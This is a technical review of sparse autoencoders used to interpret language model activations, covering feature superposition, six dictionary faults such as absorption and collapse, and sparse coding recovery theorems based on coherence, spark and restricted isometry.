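# Redundant, collapsed and split features in learned dictionaries, and what sparse coding theory says about them

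## Feature dictionaries and the ways they go wrong

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. An activation has from a few hundred to many thousand entries, depending on the model. The later layers work only from these vectors, so the vectors must contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far. Single entries are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature dictionary instead uses a long list of directions in the activation space, learned from data so that adding up a few of them rebuilds any given activation. Researchers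 hope that each direction stands for one property that a person could name.

That hope rests on the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ and the activation is the sum $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the input. A token in a French sentence about a dog would then have an activation close to the sum of the "French" direction, the "dog" direction and a handful of others. The strengths can be complicated functions of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

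A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and language presumably has more than $n$ properties worth tracking. Far more directions fit if they can be slightly off perpendicular, but a reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active, which is called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, in which two features share a single line, one pointing to $+1$ and the other to $-1$. Reading the positive part for one and the negative part for the other gives the right answer unless both are present, in which case they cancel. If each is present independently on one input in a hundred, they cancel on one input in ten thousand. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition,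 and it is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary together with a quick method for using it. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries and let $m$ be the number of latents, usually much larger than $n$. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the two halves are

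$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (size $m \times n$) and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ give each latent a score. The sparsifier $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero, which leaves the code $f(x)$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ (size $n \times m$) has the atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$ as its columns. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the atoms weighted by the code, plus a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. Each latent therefore has two vectors, which need not match: an encoder row, which together with the bias and the sparsifier determines when the latent fires, and a decoder column, which determines what it then adds to the reconstruction.

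Training minimises a loss that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in a form general enough for most variants:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ penalizes codes that are not sparse, with weight $\lambda$. Some variants include the auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, to revive idle latents. No term measures meaning or the angles between atoms.

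The variants differ mainly in the sparsifier. The original recipe uses a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and its penalty $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the code. This penalty also shrinks the values of latents that ought to fire. Training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the atoms and scaling down the code, so Bricken and colleagues fix every atom at length one. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps the $B \times K$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses BatchTopK for its larger experiments. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and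 penalises the number of nonzero entries directly. In all these variants, sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents that fire per input.

The encoder is crude by the standards of sparse coding, the older field from which the method comes. Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem for each input, while this encoder applies one matrix and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger solver might recover features that the language model itself can't access. Theorems about the best sparse code for an input don't automatically apply to the code this encoder produces.

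### Measuring how alike the atoms are

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they are opposite. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms of a dictionary $D$. As *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey from signal processing, has it,

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|\langle d_i, d_j\rangle|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

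Shi and colleagues show how overlap affects recovery using three atoms of length one in a plane, at 120° to each other: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $d_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Each pair has cosine $-\tfrac12$, so the coherence $\mu$ is $\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the inner products with the three atoms are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If the first two are active together at that strength, the inner products are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$, so the ReLU keeps the right atoms but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors add up to zero and no method can distinguish the result from an empty input. Only the support, the set of active atoms, differs between these cases, since the coherence is the same in all three. This is why recovery theorems put conditions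 on the code as well as on the angles between atoms.

Adding a fourth atom at 10° from $d_1$ raises the coherence from 0.5 to 0.985, and it becomes unclear which of these two neighbours should represent an activation that lies between them.

Some overlap is unavoidable when $m > n$. The Welch bound gives a lower limit, $\mu \geq \sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. For three atoms in two dimensions the limit is exactly $\tfrac12$, so no arrangement has less overlap than the triangle. For 49,152 atoms in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the limit is only about 0.036. Even for directions drawn at random, the largest cosine would be only a little over 0.2, so crowding alone doesn't explain near-copies in a dictionary of that size.

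Because $\mu$ measures the worst case, a single pair of near-copies among ten thousand latents raises it almost to 1. Work on SAEs therefore often uses an average, which one such pair barely changes. *C2R* (2026), following Bussmann and colleagues, takes each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averages over the dictionary. Because $\mu$ also ignores signs, two opposite features on a line have $\mu = 1$, its maximum, even though a ReLU separates them whenever only one is active.

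### Six faults

Duplicates are latents whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction. Suppose two latents both have the direction for base64, a scheme that writes binary data as strings of letters and digits. They can split a total activation of 4 as 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, with the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty of 4. A penalty that counts nonzero activations is higher when both latents fire at once, but it is the same whether one latent fires on all base64 strings or each fires on different ones.

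Splitting happens between dictionaries of different sizes, when one feature of the small dictionary appears in the larger one as several narrower latents. Base64 is the standard example here too. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. The three favoured letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. This isn't obviously a fault. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model holds tight clusters of similar features, which a small dictionary summarises. Bussmann and colleagues worry that if commas, periods and question marks each have a latent and punctuation has none, the dictionary may lack a concept that the model uses. The general direction is then present only as a component of the narrow atoms. Let $p$ be the direction for punctuation and $c$ and $q$ the parts specific to commas and periods, all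 perpendicular and of length one. The atoms $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ have cosine $\tfrac12$, which reflects a real similarity between commas and periods.

In absorption, a general latent remains in the dictionary but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the fault, gives the example of a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". A second latent, for the word "short", fires there instead, and its decoder vector contains the "starts with S" direction as well as its own. The reconstruction is still correct, but it uses one active latent where representing the two features separately would take two. This happens when the features form a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Someone who inspects only the inputs on which the general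 latent fires will find nothing wrong with it. The angle between the two decoder vectors may not reveal the fault either. If the part of the second vector specific to "short" is $k$ times as long as the "starts with S" part and perpendicular to it, the cosine between the two vectors is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which is 0.71 for $k=1$ and 0.12 for $k=8$.

Composition can occur even when the features have no hierarchy. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, with colour independent of shape, six latents suffice, and two of them fire for "red square". Leask and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary can instead have nine latents, one per combination, so that only one has to fire. This code is sparser, but it has no latent for "red", and its atoms are more similar to each other. The six original directions can all be perpendicular, with $\mu = 0$, whereas the atom for "red square",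 $(\text{red} + \text{square})/\sqrt2$, has cosine $\tfrac12$ with each of the four combinations that share its colour or its shape.

In collapse, different features end up sharing one direction and can no longer be told apart. Elhage and colleagues describe two features $a$ and $b$ that tend to occur together, in a network with room for only one. The network keeps $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and drops $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, the component that would distinguish them. In a language model, Bricken and colleagues suspect that one latent in a small dictionary, which fires on every token "P" at the start of a word, stands for many features that respond to "P" in different contexts. A collapsed latent fires when any of its features is present, whereas the "red square" latent needs both of its features. The network in Elhage and colleagues' example corresponds to the language model, not the SAE. If the language model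 itself has merged two features, a dictionary with one atom for both describes it correctly. Shi and colleagues therefore insist that anyone who calls a merged latent an error must first say what it was supposed to recover.

A dead latent never fires on the data. Some dead latents are harmless, such as one for Tibetan script on a corpus that contains no Tibetan. A dead latent is a problem when its encoder score stays below the threshold even on inputs that its decoder vector would help reconstruct. Ordinary training can't reactivate it, because a ReLU passes back no gradient when its output is zero. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The auxiliary term in TopK training uses the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

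| Fault | Decoder vectors | Firing pattern | Similar atoms expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Nearly the same vector, twice or more | Together, or in turns on different inputs | Yes, cosine near 1 |
| Splitting | Narrow atoms that share the general direction | Each mainly on its own part of the old latent's cases | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Absorption | General atom correct; specific atom contains the general direction too | General latent silent where the specific one fires | Somewhat, possibly very little |
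| Composition | Sums of the directions of independent features | Only on the combination | Yes, where combinations share an ingredient |
| Collapse | One atom between several true directions | On any of the merged features | No, the atom to compare it with is missing |
| Dead latent | Anything | Never | No |

### Faults of direction and faults of firing

Given the true directions, one could in principle find duplicates and collapse by examining the decoder alone. A dead latent is identified only by its failure to fire. Absorption affects both the decoder and firing, since the general latent has a good decoder vector but a defective encoder, while the specific latent fires correctly but has a contaminated decoder vector.

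The distinction has a precise form. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how far two latents fire alike by

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The value is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. They prove that $\rho$ and the cosine of the decoder vectors place no constraint on each other, even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly. Two base64 latents with the same atom, one for e-mails and one for web pages, have cosine 1 and $\rho = 0$. Two perpendicular atoms whose latents always fire in the same proportion have cosine 0 and $\rho = 1$, and probably represent one feature cut in half.

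Their idealised model of splitting is the same kind of case as the base64 pair. It replaces a latent of strength $z$ with several pieces, each equal to $z$ on its own share of the inputs and zero elsewhere. All the pieces have the same decoder vector, so only their firing pattern distinguishes them from duplicates. Similar atoms also affect the reconstruction jointly only when they fire together. In the average squared length of the sum of all contributions, a pair $j,k$ contributes the term $2\,\mathbb{E}[f_jf_k]\langle d_j,d_k\rangle$, which is zero if the two never fire together.

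High cosine similarity between decoder vectors is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats it as a sign of redundant and composite features, and *C2R* treats it as a sign of overlapping information. The vectors do overlap, but the overlap can come from duplicates, pieces of a split feature, composites that share a component, or an accurate dictionary of features that really are alike. A low average cosine is also compatible with any number of dead or collapsed latents.

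### What has to be explained

Theorems in sparse coding theory guarantee that the true atoms, or the true codes, can be found under certain conditions, which typically concern how distinct the atoms are, how many are active at once and how the coefficients vary. Applying these theorems to a language model takes further assumptions. Shi and colleagues include among them that features are linear and one-dimensional and that a single layer contains them. Do the six faults occur because some of these conditions fail, and if so, which? Does forcing the atoms apart remove the faults?

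The answers can differ because recovery theorems concern the coherence of the true directions, which generated the data, while a coherence penalty acts on the learned ones. With colours and shapes, the true directions can be perpendicular while the learned combinations have cosine $\tfrac12$, so a penalty pushes the learned atoms towards the true directions. If a model holds base64 letters and base64 digits in nearly the same direction, the true directions are themselves coherent, and the same penalty pushes correct atoms away from them. For "starts with S" and "short", the true directions may be distinct, but the independence condition fails because one feature never occurs without the other. A penalty on similar atoms would affect the contaminated "short" atom when its cosine with the general one is 0.71, but would have little effect when it is 0.12.

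## Proofs from sparse coding: when distinct features can be recovered

An SAE has to learn the dictionary and the code for each input together. Sparse coding theory began with the easier problem of finding the code when the dictionary is known. In that setting, one can work out exactly how much similar atoms hinder recovery of the code.

### A known dictionary

Take the true atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$ as given, all of length one, and suppose that an activation is exactly $x = Df$, where the code $f$ has $k$ nonzero entries. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many other codes also produce $x$. Donoho and Elad proved that every one of them has more nonzero entries than $f$, provided that

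$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu(D)}\right).$$

The proof, which Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, set out in full, rests on a simple idea. If a second code $g$ also produces $x$, then $D(f-g) = 0$, so the atoms used by $f$ or $g$ are linearly dependent: some weighted sum of them vanishes. A small set of nearly perpendicular atoms can't do this. Suppose $c_1d_1 + \dots + c_pd_p = 0$, and let $c_1$ be the weight with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product with $d_1$ gives

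$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{j=2}^{p} c_j\langle d_1, d_j\rangle\Big| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|,$$

and therefore $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The two codes have at least that many nonzero entries between them, so if $f$ has fewer than half, $g$ has more than half.

A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. The sharp condition is $k < \text{spark}/2$. Coherence gives only a lower bound on the spark, but the spark itself is very hard to compute. For three atoms at 120° in a plane, $\mu = \tfrac12$ and the spark is 3, so the theorem covers one active atom. It can't cover two because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, so an activation with two equally strong features also has a sparser code that uses a single atom. That code needs a negative coefficient, which a ReLU can't produce. The theorem allows coefficients of either sign, so its condition is stricter than an SAE needs.

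Trying every set of $k$ atoms takes too much computation, but two practical methods provably find the right code under the same bound. Basis pursuit chooses the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reconstruct $x$ exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with $x$, subtracts its fit, and repeats on the remainder, refitting all chosen atoms each time. If the strongest active feature has strength $c$, its atom has an absolute inner product of at least $c(1-(k-1)\mu)$ with $x$, while an inactive atom has at most $ck\mu$. The active atom's is guaranteed to be larger when $k < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$.

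An SAE's encoder computes all feature activations in one pass, without subtracting any feature's contribution along the way, so the weakest active feature has to stand out, not just the strongest. If the encoder rows equal the atoms and the weakest active feature is $r$ times as strong as the strongest, the same argument gives the stricter condition $k < \tfrac12(1 + r/\mu)$.

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, replaced coherence with a condition on the particular atoms that are active. Let $A$ be the matrix of active atoms, which must be linearly independent. The best approximation of another atom $d$ by the active ones has coefficients $A^+d$, where $A^+ = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$. The exact recovery condition is

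$$\max_{d\ \text{inactive}} \|A^+d\|_1 < 1.$$

Both methods then find the right atoms and coefficients. For basis pursuit, suppose another code $g$ also satisfies $x = Dg$. It must use at least one inactive atom. Applying $A^+$ to $x = Dg$ expresses the true coefficients as a sum of the vectors $A^+d_j$ weighted by $g_j$. Each active atom adds at most $|g_j|$ to the L1 norm of this sum, and each inactive atom that $g$ uses adds less than $|g_j|$, so the true code has a smaller L1 norm than $g$.

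The condition distinguishes cases that coherence treats alike. If one atom is active and an inactive atom lies 10° away, the best approximation of the inactive atom by the active one has coefficient 0.985. The condition holds, though it leaves only 0.015 for overlap with any other active atoms. The condition fails if perpendicular atoms for "red" and "square" are both active and the dictionary also contains the composite $(\text{red}+\text{square})/\sqrt2$, because the composite's coefficients are 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Basis pursuit would use the composite, which reconstructs a red square with an L1 norm of 1.41 instead of 2. The composite therefore causes an error even though its cosine with each ingredient is only 0.71, while the near-copy at 0.985 does not.

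Nobody knows in advance which atoms will be active, so Tropp also gave a test for the whole dictionary. The cumulative coherence $\mu_1(k)$ is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and $k$ others, and the exact recovery condition holds for every set of $k$ atoms if $\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$. In one of Tropp's examples, each atom resembles its close neighbours and hardly any others. The dictionary's coherence is 0.2, which by itself guarantees recovery of at most two active atoms. But its cumulative coherence stays below $\tfrac12$ for every $k$, so recovery is guaranteed for any finite number of active atoms.

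### The guarantee at the size of an SAE

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, worked with an SAE of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model whose activations have 2,304 entries. For those sizes the Welch bound is

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{65{,}536 - 2{,}304}{2{,}304 \times 65{,}535}} \approx 0.0205,$$

and $\tfrac12(1 + 1/0.0205)$ is a little under 25. Even the best conceivable dictionary of this shape therefore has a guarantee for at most 24 active atoms. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions the lowest possible coherence is about 0.0325, and the guarantee ends at 15. The number of latents hardly matters once it is large, because the Welch bound approaches $1/\sqrt n$ and the limit on $k$ approaches $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt n)$.

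Miller and colleagues let 20 latents fire on each token, which would fit within the limit of 24, but an L0 of 40 is common and values above 100 occur. The theorem requires about 6,200 dimensions to cover 40 active atoms in a large dictionary, and nearly 40,000 to cover 100. L0 is also an average, so some tokens have more active latents than these figures.

In real dictionaries, the largest cosine between two atoms is well above the Welch bound. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions it would be about 0.13, and the guarantee would then cover at most four active atoms. A single pair with cosine $\tfrac13$ or more reduces that to one. Trained SAEs have many such pairs, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their codes on ordinary text.

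Near-copies matter most when the reconstruction is inexact, as it always is in an SAE. Suppose that a code with $k$ nonzero entries satisfies the coherence condition and reconstructs $x$ to within an error $\varepsilon$. By a stability theorem in Bruckstein and colleagues, the sparsest code that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ differs from it by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\mu(2k-1)}}.$$

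For one active atom in the 120° triangle, this bound is $2.8\varepsilon$. Adding a fourth atom 10° from one of the three raises it to about $16\varepsilon$. Using that neighbour in place of the true atom changes the reconstruction by only 17% of its length, so a method that tolerates errors of this size may select either one.

### Beyond the worst case

The coherence bound is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues tested recovery beyond the bound with a dictionary of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the bound guarantees recovery only for codes with one active atom. For each number of active atoms, they generated 100 codes with random supports and Gaussian coefficients. Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both recovered the true codes with up to 26 active atoms. The dictionary's spark is 101, so any code with up to 50 active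 atoms is the unique sparsest one for its signal.

The gap arises because the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add in the same direction. With random signs, most of the overlaps cancel, and the total grows like $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. A typical cosine between random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02. If 40 features are active with strength 1, overlaps of that size could add up to a false reading of 0.83 on an inactive atom. The typical false reading is only 0.13, though, and the largest among 65,000 inactive atoms is about 0.55, so even a single pass would usually separate false readings from the true ones near 1. With 100 active features, the largest false reading is about 0.9, which would exceed some of the true ones, although a method that subtracts what it has already explained could still do better.

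Unlike the worst-case theorem, this average-case reasoning assumes that features active together are unrelated in direction. There is little reason to expect this in text. If 20 active features on the same subject each have a cosine of 0.1 with some inactive atom, the overlaps add up to 2, twice the reading that an active feature would produce on its own.

The restricted isometry property avoids assumptions about supports by looking at small sets of atoms rather than pairs. A dictionary has it for codes with up to $k$ nonzero entries, with constant $\delta_k$, if every such code $c$ satisfies

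$$(1-\delta_k)\|c\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dc\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_k)\|c\|_2^2.$$

For perpendicular atoms, $\delta_k$ would be zero. A small $\delta_k$ means that any $k$ atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular, even when their overlaps are added together. Coherence gives only the crude bound $\delta_k \le (k-1)\mu$. According to *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014), basis pursuit needs a number of dimensions that grows like $k^2$ under a coherence condition, but only like $k\log(m/k)$ under restricted isometry. For 100 active atoms out of 65,536, the second condition requires about 650 dimensions times a constant, compared with the nearly 40,000 required above.

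Random dictionaries tend to have the restricted isometry property, but a dictionary with near-copies doesn't. For two atoms 10° apart, $d_1 - d_2$ has a squared length of 0.03, compared with 2 for perpendicular atoms, so $\delta_2$ is at least 0.985. Work on SAEs has since proposed a relaxed version of the condition. If a dictionary has only a few near-copies, recovery is better on average than restricted isometry suggests, because the pairs do no harm on inputs that involve neither member.

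### An unknown dictionary

The results so far assume that the true atoms are known. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore presents a small $k\mu$ as intuition for why sparsity helps an SAE, not as a recovery theorem. When the dictionary must also be learned from the data, the data can be ambiguous even if the atoms are perfectly distinct. Zhao notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

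The same problem arises in the absorption example, where "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the "starts with S" direction $s$ and the part $t$ specific to "short" are perpendicular, the true dictionary has $\mu = 0$, and anyone who knows it can recover the code exactly. But because $t$ never appears alone, the atoms $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ reconstruct the data equally well with no more active atoms.

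#### Uniqueness

Proofs that the data determine the dictionary therefore combine a condition on the atoms with one on the supports. All activations with a given support of $k$ atoms lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. If the spark exceeds $2k$, the subspaces of two supports meet only in the span of the atoms they share, so the intersection of all the subspaces that contain a given atom is the line through that atom. If the data include enough exact activations from every support, with coefficients in general position, then only one dictionary, up to the order and sign of its atoms, fits them with $k$ active atoms per input. The condition on the atoms is the same as when the dictionary is known, but the data must now also cover every support, and there are about $10^{78}$ ways to choose 20 atoms from 65,536.

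Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, loosened these requirements. They showed that some or all of the original atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or its size is overestimated. Allowing for an overestimated size is useful for SAEs, since whoever trains one has to guess the number of latents. But a uniqueness theorem describes the best solution without giving a method for finding it.

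#### Local minima

Gradient training follows a loss downhill, so it helps to know whether the loss has a minimum near the truth. Gribonval and Schnass studied this in 2010 for data without noise, apart from possible outliers, and for a dictionary with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Geng and colleagues extended the noiseless analysis to larger dictionaries. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012), in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*, added noise. Their loss is the average over inputs of

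$$\min_f\ \tfrac12\|x - Df\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1,$$

which is essentially the original SAE loss with an exact solver in place of the encoder.

They proved that every dictionary at a certain distance from the true one has a higher loss than the true one, so there must be a local minimum within that distance. The loss has an explicit formula once the signs and positions of the nonzero coefficients are known. Much of the proof therefore uses low coherence to show that the solver finds the right signs on most inputs, both for the true dictionary and for those close to it.

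Such proofs usually require $k\mu$ to stay bounded as the problem grows. Jenatton and colleagues need the slightly stronger condition that $k\mu$ times the dictionary's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the dictionary can lengthen a code, is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\log m}$. With 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the spectral norm is at least 5.3. For 20 active atoms at the lowest possible coherence, the product is at least 2.2, while $1/\sqrt{\log m}$ is 0.3. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't tell from these numbers whether it applies, but they give little reason to think it does. The number of samples must also grow roughly like $nm^3$, which here is over $10^{17}$, ignoring constants.

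Their simulations suggest that these requirements are too pessimistic. The error depended on coherence much less than the bound implies, and training from a random dictionary gave about the same error as training from the true one. The theorem can't explain why random starts worked, because it covers only dictionaries close to the true one. The simulated data also satisfied the model's assumptions about supports.

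Those assumptions are hard to reconcile with language. Every atom must be active equally often, and every pair must be equally likely to be active together. With 20 active atoms out of 65,536, "starts with S" would be active only about three in every 10,000 times that "short" is, when in reality it is active every time. The nonzero coefficients must also be independent, never close to zero, and centred on zero, whereas an SAE's latent activations are never negative.

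#### Algorithms with proofs

Arora and colleagues dispensed with the good starting point. Practical dictionary learning usually alternates between improving the code and improving the dictionary, and they point out that from a poor start it can settle on a dictionary whose atoms are too coherent for sparse recovery, though in practice it often works. Their algorithm first finds out which samples share an atom, without knowing any atoms:

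1. Compute the inner product of each pair of samples. If the samples share no atom, it is small with high probability, because the many small overlaps have random signs.
2. Connect the samples whose inner product is large, and look for large groups in the resulting graph. Each group collects the samples in which one particular atom is active, and a sample with $k$ active atoms belongs to $k$ groups. Tests on three samples at a time keep the overlapping groups apart.
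3. Within each group, find the direction in which the samples vary most. This is an estimate of the shared atom.
4. Refine all the estimates together by repeated averaging.

The proof holds for $k$ up to a small constant times $\sqrt n/\log n$ for the least coherent dictionaries. This bound grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$, close to the coherence limit for a known dictionary. For 2,304 dimensions, $\sqrt n/\log n$ is about 6. The coefficients must average zero, have sizes within a fixed range and be independent once the support is fixed. The algorithm tolerates Gaussian noise if it has more samples.

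The condition on supports is weaker than equal pairing. All atoms must be active at roughly similar rates, and any three may be active together at most a constant factor more often than if they were independent. Methods from the related field of independent component analysis need full independence among any four atoms when the dictionary is larger than the space. Hierarchies still break the weaker condition. If "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the two occur together more often than independence predicts, by a factor of one over the frequency of "starts with S". If "starts with S" is active at the average rate of 20 in 65,536, that factor is over 3,000. If it is much more common, the factor is smaller, but the rates are no longer similar. A second theorem by Arora and colleagues allows stronger dependence but limits $k$ to about $n^{1/4}$, which is 7 here.

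Agarwal and colleagues published two other algorithms at about the same time. As Arora and colleagues describe them, one requires independent coefficients of $+1$ or $-1$, and the other alternates between updating the code and the dictionary, and converges to the true dictionary from a good initial one. Both limit $k$ to the order of $n^{1/4}$ or $n^{1/6}$. A later method allows $k$ to grow almost in proportion to $n$ under weaker assumptions, but takes much longer to run. The limit near $\sqrt n$ therefore comes from particular methods and proofs rather than from the problem itself.

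The second column of the table lists conditions on coherence or, more broadly, on the atoms' geometry, and the third lists conditions on how features occur together.

| Result | Atoms (coherence) | Supports (co-occurrence) | Coefficients | Noise and starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dictionary: coherence bound | $k < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$ | Any $k$ atoms | Any | Exact data; a stability version allows bounded error |
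| Known dictionary: exact recovery condition | No inactive atom is too easy to build from the active ones | Depends on which atoms are active | Any | Exact data |
| Known dictionary: restricted isometry | Every small set is nearly perpendicular | Any small set | Any | Exact data in the basic case |
| Unknown dictionary: uniqueness | Spark above $2k$ in the basic version | Many different combinations | General position | Exact data in the basic version; no algorithm |
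| Unknown dictionary: local minimum | $k\mu$ times the spectral norm is small | Equal rates; all pairs equally likely | Independent, centred on zero, never close to zero | Independent noise; covers only the neighbourhood of the truth |
| Unknown dictionary: grouping samples | Low coherence, with $k$ below about $\sqrt n/\log n$ | Similar rates; limited excess of joint activity | Average zero, limited range, independent given the support | Gaussian noise allowed; no starting dictionary |
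| Unknown dictionary: alternating from a good start | Low coherence, with $k$ of order $n^{1/4}$ or $n^{1/6}$ | Sparse supports | Conditions vary between the two papers | Needs a good initial dictionary |

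## Proofs about sparse autoencoders: when training recovers the features

The theorems discussed so far assume an exact solver or a purpose-built algorithm, whereas an SAE encodes in a single pass and learns by gradient descent. Recent theorems deal with SAEs directly and concern three different goals. The first is for the learned atoms to match the directions that generated the data. The second is to get the same dictionary on every training run, which researchers can check on a language model without knowing the true directions. The third is to get the same code for a given input on every run.

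Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true features. If every run produces a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short", the dictionary is stable but wrong. A stable dictionary also doesn't guarantee stable codes.

### Features that almost never occur together

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, aim at the truth in a very simple setting. An activation is $x = Df$, where $D$ holds the true atoms. The entries of $f$ are independent, and each is zero with probability $S$ and positive otherwise. The SAE has no biases and uses one matrix $W$ to encode and its transpose to decode. Training minimises

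$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - W^\top\sigma(Wx)\|_2^2,$$

which contains no sparsity penalty.

Their recovery theorem concerns the limit $S \to 1$, where inputs with two active features become negligible next to inputs with one. A good $W$ therefore only has to handle the features one at a time. Let the encoder rows be the true atoms, $W = D^\top$, and let feature $u$ be active alone with strength 1. Its own latent has score 1, and every other latent $j$ has score $\langle d_j, d_u\rangle$. If no two atoms have a positive inner product (non-positive interference), the ReLU sets all the other scores to zero. The code and the reconstruction are then exact, so no other $W$ has a lower loss.

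Both conditions are restrictive. The average number of active features per input must be far below one, while SAEs on language models commonly use 40 active latents. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $2n$ directions with no positive inner product between any two, which would limit Gemma 2 2B to 4,608 features. TopK with $k=1$ avoids this second limit because a unit vector always has its largest inner product with itself.

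Cui and colleagues show how the same encoder shrinks or loses features when several are active at once. Suppose the features $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (0,-1)$ have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, leaving the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$. The encoder's scores are 0.5, 0.2 and $-0.2$, so the code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The second feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, the third is missing, and the first appears strongest although it was the weakest.

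The reconstruction is nevertheless perfect. The error in the code is $r = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$, with squared length 1.28, but $Dr = 0$. In general, for $W = D^\top$, the squared error in the activation minus the squared error in the code is

$$r^\top(D^\top D - I)\,r.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $D^\top D - I$ are the cosines between the true atoms, and a penalty on the SAE's own atoms can't change them. A better encoder wouldn't help in this example either, because the true code and the sparser code $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ produce the same activation.

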